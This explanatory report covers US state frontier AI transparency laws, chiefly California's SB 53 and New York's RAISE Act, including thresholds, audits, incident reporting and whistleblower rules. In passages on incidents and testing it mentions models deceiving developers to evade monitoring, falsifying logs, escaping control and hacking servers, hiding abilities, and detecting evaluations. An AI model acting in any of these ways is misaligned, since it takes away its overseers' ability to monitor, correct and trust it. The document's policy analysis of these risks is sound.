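# Frontier AI transparency laws in US states and the debate over mandatory third-party audits

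## What the laws cover and how they came about

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state statutes that require the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly audit by an outside body, starting in 2028. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

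The laws respond to a shortage of evidence that outsiders can check. Most of what is known about the dangers of a frontier model comes from the company that built it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI decided how much of those results to publish, and readers had little means of testing the warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected this and similar warnings from the companies' own documents.

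They also drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they had made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models in use. Many companies' terms of service also prohibited safety research, so outside researchers who exposed a flaw risked a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

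This matters because a firm can hold good evidence of harm for years without the public learning of it. ExxonMobil's scientists modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw the comparison, say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also argue that AI developers cannot, on their own, fully understand so new and complex a technology or its risks. Publishing everything a developer knows would therefore still leave gaps.

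### Training compute and the two tiers

Legislators settled on training compute to decide which companies to cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters, all active, trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

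All three state laws set their threshold at that figure, a one followed by 26 zeros. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a failed forerunner of these laws, defined a large computing cluster as one that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters take longer because they run well below their theoretical maximum. A supporting statement in a California Legislature analysis puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

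A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The compute threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and the revenue threshold is a proxy for whether the company can afford to comply.

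OpenAI is in the upper tier. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, the company released a governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Developers in the lower tier are harder to name with confidence, because companies seldom publish how much compute they use for training. The typical case would be a start-up that spends several hundred million dollars of investors' money on one very large training run before it has sold much. In California it would have to publish a report with each release but not a safety framework.

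EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, falls outside both tiers, judging by its openly released Pythia models. The largest has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. A bank or hospital that only uses another company's model also falls outside both tiers, whatever its size.

As Mondaq interprets the laws, a state's law covers developers anywhere in the world if people in that state can use their models. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations excludes more developers than location does. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high, and so covers more models. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, coverage under the state laws will depend much more on the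 revenue test.

Any such threshold is crude because danger rises gradually, with no sharp cutoff. Lawmakers choose compute partly because it can be measured. Bommasani and colleagues still call thresholds necessary, provided governments can revise the number or replace the measure. There is now a dispute over whether the 10^26 threshold still picks out the right models.

### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and licensing

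Much of the debate about these laws concerns four instruments that are easy to confuse. Suppose a lab promises to test whether a new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon before releasing it, and to withhold the model if it can.

A disclosure rule requires a lab to publish what testing it promises to do. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can then hold the lab to that text, and other labs can see what it considers adequate. However, outsiders can't tell from the promise alone whether the lab ran the tests.

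In an evaluation, an outsider tests the model itself. A team of biologists might spend two weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of it, and might succeed where the lab's own staff had failed. The value of such a test depends on how much access the team had, who paid it and what it was free to publish. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose all of this, since the public may otherwise assume that any outside test certifies the model as safe. They also cite evidence that models can often detect a test, in which case the results may understate the danger.

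An auditor might check whether a lab ran the bioweapons test it had promised, on the version it released and before the release date, and whether the right person signed off on the result. An audit could reveal that the lab tested an early version and then released a stronger one. But if the auditor's only standard is the lab's own promise, a lab that promised a weak test could still get a clean report. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on how precisely the promise is written. Apparently for this reason, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

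Under licensing, a lab submits its evidence to a state agency and may not release the model until the agency approves. None of the three state laws requires this. Even SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills, let the developer judge whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill forbade the release of a model that did, and the state's remedy was to sue.

People who write about AI policy often fail to distinguish evaluation from audit, as Bommasani and colleagues do in places. One of their arguments for outside scrutiny is that thousands of people are willing to probe models for flaws. This is a good reason to let outsiders test models, but it does little to support audits, which a few firms with confidential access to a lab's records would have to carry out.

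### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

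From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, listed any breaches of the law and assessed the company's internal controls. The developer would then have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the state attorney general could have demanded the full one. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute threshold.

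Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting or given it sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

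Newsom agreed with Wiener on many points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not mention the audits and raised no specific objection to the shutdown duty. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which keeps a compute threshold of the kind he had criticized and drops the audits. The reasons he gave for the veto therefore do not explain what SB 53 kept and dropped.

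### The California report and the turn to transparency

Alongside the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise the state. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. The report did not endorse any bill. Its central principle was "trust but verify," meaning that the state should rely on developers' expertise, since they know the technology best, while making sure that others can independently confirm their claims.

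For the trusting half, the group proposed that developers publish information about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. Bommasani and colleagues addressed the worry that this would expose trade secrets or help attackers. They argued that AI companies were so far below any sensible limit on disclosure that they could reveal much more with little or no downside. For instance, a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. The low index scores make this argument plausible, at least for general information about risks.

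The verification measures included legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, as well as a system for reporting harmful incidents. The group said that disclosure alone is "often insufficient" and treated "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing changes, as a serious concern. It also predicted that combining disclosure with outside verification would set off a race to the top, as companies with weak practices attracted scrutiny. This prediction rested on reasoning about incentives, as no state had tried the combination on AI companies by mid-2025.

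Wiener took up the report within weeks. On July 9, 2025, he announced amendments to SB 53, until then a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the new text would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. A California State Assembly analysis called the result much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown capability requirement, duties that applied before training, yearly audits and penalties tied to compute cost.

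California's law thus relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, both of which can expose a false claim, but it does not require routine checks by an outside body. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

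### The state laws as of December 2026

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad online safety law, uses the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. According to National Law Review's *SB 5* (2026), it only requires frontier developers to protect whistleblowers and large ones to also provide anonymous internal channels for reporting concerns, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Because it does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state, it is related to the other three laws but is not a fourth law of the same kind.

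Utah came closer to a full version with HB 286, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House said in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, names only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier oversight laws. The dates below cover those three states and Connecticut, which has narrower provisions. The Illinois dates come from National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and California's starting date comes from National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

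- September 29, 2025: California, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In force since January 1, 2026.
- December 2025: New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- May 27, 2026: Connecticut, SB 5. Whistleblower protection from October 1, 2026; internal reporting channels from January 1, 2027.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Takes effect January 1, 2027, with the audits and most other duties starting in 2028.

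## California's SB 53: publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer choose how to manage catastrophic risk, but requires the developer to publish its approach and follow it. Almost all of the law's duties depend on how it defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

### The definition of catastrophic risk

In the enacted text, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be that this activity will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

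- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

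These conditions exclude some very large harms. For example, the cyberattack item does not apply if a criminal gang steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because people were supervising the model. The weapons item does apply if terrorists use a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent, even though people directed the whole plot. The legal research institute LawAI reaches the same reading in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and adds that a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths through separate events and still fall outside the definition, which requires a single incident.

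### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The core of the framework is a sequence of decisions. The company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses whether a model has reached them, and applies safeguards based on the results. It then reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also describe the company's approach to:

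- national and international standards and industry best practices;
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy in order to run the model;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- updates to the framework;
- risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

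The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, explains that developers only have to state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that states it uses no outside assessors would therefore seem to comply on that point.

SB 53's legal force comes from requiring companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose a company promises in its framework to do two weeks of outside bioweapons testing before each release, then releases a model after only three days of testing. California's attorney general could sue even if the model turned out to be harmless. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing", the same three days would probably raise no legal problem. Each precise promise adds to a company's legal exposure,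 which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

A company can also change the promises in its framework without approval from a state agency. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to allow a company to weaken a safeguard, release a model the next week and publish the new framework afterward. However, the transparency report at release would have to describe the steps the company took under the framework.

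Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require them to send that version to the state, so an investigator would presumably have to demand it.

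SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

### Reports on releases and on internal deployment

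A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A company below the revenue threshold need only include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these in a system card, the technical document that many labs already publish with a new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* that comparable disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators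 instead.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A lab could therefore use a powerful model internally to write its code for a year without publishing anything specific about that model.

California addresses this gap with a confidential filing. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they notify the office in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about these assessments public. The enacted law exempts the summaries from California's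 public records act and requires the office to limit access to staff who need them.

### Critical safety incidents

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm to have already happened.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Resulting harm, which could be property damage alone |
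| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under this list, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. A model could also escape its developer's control and break into another company's servers without triggering the loss-of-control item. In September 2026, the state said that an intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

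The deception item is the only one that can warn the state before any harm occurs. Falsifying activity logs during ordinary work might qualify, but a model doing the same in a test designed to provoke it would not. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders will rarely be able to challenge that judgment, because the evidence is on the company's own systems.

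Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York requires ordinary reports within 72 hours, according to a guide to these laws by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

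A report must give the date, a short, plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal deployment. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office must review only those from developers. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. According to LawAI, the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

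The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymized and combined. Until the first summary appears, the public has no official count of reported incidents. Even then, the office may have to leave out many details, because there are so few companies that readers could often guess which one an incident involved.

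### Whistleblower protection and the late amendments

If a developer hides an incident or violates its own safety framework, outsiders may find out only if an employee reports it. California already protected employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to ignore its framework or mislead people about its compliance, so any employee can now report either violation to the state with legal protection. LawAI considers this SB 53's main success on whistleblowing.

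Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is narrower and applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

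If a lab skipped a safety test that its framework promised, a junior engineer in the advertising department who reported this to the attorney general would be protected. If the lab ran every promised test but the engineer still believed the model could help cause a pandemic, the engineer would probably have no protection under SB 53 for reporting this concern, while a member of the safety team would. A contractor hired to attack the model and find its flaws would be unprotected in both cases. LawAI notes that labs often give such work to contractors.

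Courts may have to decide which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. For these protections, the law defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, including unauthorized access to model weights that causes only property damage. LawAI argues that a broad reading could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading might cover only part of a safety team.

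Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for making reports. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director the employee has accused. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

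LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it expects damages from a lawsuit to be a stronger deterrent. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* is less confident about damages. It argues that the law leaves unclear which remedies are available and will lead to long and expensive litigation.

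An investigation by the San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts extended whistleblower protections to any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, narrowed this group. The governor's working group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Two early supporters objected to the amended bill. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause.

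Encode, one of the bill's three sponsors, defended the change. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the law unfairly against their employers. Gandhi said Encode was trying to balance public protection with the labs' concern about their trade secrets. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organizations involved. The records the legislature released did not establish who had asked for the change.

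The critics are right about contractors, but SB 53 as enacted protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophic danger before harm occurs. They need reasonable cause, not proof. The Public Press therefore overstates the problem when it reports that employees generally have no protection until harm has occurred. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve past harm, only helps determine who is a covered employee. Rosenberg's worry is still partly justified, because an employee who fears 20 deaths, or who can't estimate the number, may not know whether the law applies.

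*More on SB 53*, a Substack essay, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that California already had significant whistleblower protections and that the additions have "serious side-effects".

### Penalties, revisions and federal equivalents

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a company that released three models without a promised test might owe one penalty or three. It also specifies no penalty for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, though they must also report incidents and publish transparency reports.

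The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with exactly $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for any larger company. The damage to a company's reputation from a public lawsuit could well matter more than the fine.

Enforcement also depends on staff. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state Department of Justice expected to need eight positions and about $2 million a year to review reports, investigate and sue. The department said it could not do the work without more funding.

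The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, which would have been faster.

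SB 53 also lets California accept a federal substitute for its incident reporting rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard can meet its state reporting duty by following it, even if the standard doesn't require reports to California. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. The law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports still apply.

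### Support and opposition in 2025

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025. That vote is weak evidence of support for the transparency rules, because Wiener added them only in July. The Assembly passed the expanded bill by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, a week after the last major amendments.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Besides changing the provisions on whistleblower protection and internal risk assessments, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

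Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, as did the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and dozens of other groups. The sponsors argued that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. This was a good answer to complaints about cost, but if they were right, the law would change little at companies already keeping their promises.

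SB 53's opponents were mostly business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Some said they would drop their opposition if the legislature amended the bill further. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

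The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in a letter that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that the paperwork would burden start-ups, and that detailed disclosures would help competitors and attackers. It also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that is not in the enacted law, so at least part of the letter addressed an older draft. The objection about start-ups became much weaker once the bill stopped requiring companies with $500 million or less in revenue to publish a framework. The objection about vagueness is stronger, since the law offers no test for when a risk is "material" or has "materially increased".

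### The first year

It was unclear at first which companies the law covered. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the compute threshold as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI was known to exceed the revenue threshold as well. Anthropic had nevertheless published a framework before the law took effect.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the legal requirements. It praised SB 53 for ensuring that labs could not abandon their commitments "quietly". But Anthropic says that only the compliance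 framework serves as its framework under SB 53, so the law's duty to publish and justify changes does not seem to apply to the voluntary policy.

The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

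OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report released with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

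Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The dispute is about what the framework meant and what the model could do. OpenAI's good faith might excuse a mistaken public statement about its compliance, but the duty to follow the framework has no good-faith exception. A court would have to interpret a text that OpenAI had written for its own use. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces, and this case is a good argument for more detail. The main evidence of what the model could do came from OpenAI's own tests and staff, and SB 53 gives no outside body a routine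 right to examine that evidence.

Only the attorney general could have taken the matter to court. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53. The lack of an announced case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI broke the law, since the office could still be investigating or could have decided the case was too uncertain to bring.

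Like Anthropic, OpenAI now keeps a separate document for legal compliance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is its frontier AI framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. A future complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise in the new document or made a misleading statement about its safety practices. Keeping two documents lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but it also lets the company put its strictest promises where the state can't enforce them.

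In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that the GPT-5.3-Codex case fits a wider pattern in which companies fail to keep their commitments when these conflict with a release. It objects that companies wrote the standards they judge themselves against, and that these standards are largely inadequate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

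OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

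## New York's RAISE Act: how a stricter bill was brought close to California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill went further by prohibiting developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace most of the text with California's, which they did in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report incidents sooner than SB 53 does, makes large developers register with the state, and lets a state office write further rules.

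### Four stages, three texts

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. In a memo released with it, Bores wrote that labs should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), only the safety plan and incident disclosure requirements reached the final law.

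The first Senate text of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), printed on March 27, 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The bill also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

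A company could not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with little human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance.

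The March text also required a yearly outside audit, on much the same terms as SB 1047's. The maximum penalty was 5% of what the company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $1 billion could have owed up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat.

Legislators had changed much of this by the June 9 print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both houses passed. They kept the ban on risky deployment but removed the audit, a section protecting whistleblowers, and a requirement, also found in SB 1047, that safety plans be specific enough for a third party to check. They also replaced the percentages with fixed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximum for companies that had spent more than $200 million on training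 and raised it for the others.

A New York governor who wants changes to a bill can negotiate a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as it stands and the legislature then passes a second bill with the changes. Hochul therefore signed the June text unchanged on December 19, 2025. Legislators introduced the second bill on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

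| Version | Who has the main duties | Ban on risky deployment | Maximum penalty (first, repeat) | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Yes | 5%, 15% of those costs | Yes |
| Passed, June 2025 | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Yes | $10 million, $30 million | No |
| Signed, December 19, 2025 | Same as June | Yes | $10 million, $30 million | No |
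| Amended, March 27, 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | No | $1 million, $3 million | No |

The bill texts show that legislators removed the yearly audit requirement sometime between March 27 and June 9, 2025, before either house voted. MultiState has this order right, but some accounts attribute the removal to Hochul's amendments. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) states that the act signed in December required a yearly audit and that the 2026 amendments dropped it. Cooley appears to have mistaken parts of the March text for the signed act, since it also describes the whistleblower section as part of that act.

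### Hochul's reasons and the objections to the bill

Hochul explained the changes in a memo accompanying her signature. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York's rules to match California's. MultiState reports that she had threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with that of SB 53, and that Bores then negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's provisions.

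Her complaint about specificity had some merit. The June text did not define "unreasonable risk" or the "appropriate safeguards" that developers had to put in place, and a company could have faced a $10 million penalty before anyone was hurt. But legislators could have fixed the vague wording by tying the ban to stated test results or to the company's own risk thresholds. The vagueness also does not explain why the penalties fell by 90%.

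Before Hochul signed, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* made a related objection, arguing that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates the office's power, because the attorney general would have chosen which companies to sue, but a court would have decided whether they had broken the law. Still, a company about to release a model could not have known how a court would rule, and might have delayed the release or settled a weak case against it.

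Other critics warned that the bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". The concern about fragmentation became much weaker when New York adopted California's definitions of terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". A company can now write one safety framework for both states, although it must still track different deadlines and filings.

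### What New York adds to California's rules

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

If engineers find strong evidence that a model has deceived them to escape monitoring, in a way that sharply raises the risk of a catastrophe, the company must report it within 72 hours, even if its investigation will take weeks. It can amend the report later. New York also copied California's 24-hour alert for the most urgent incidents, which does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

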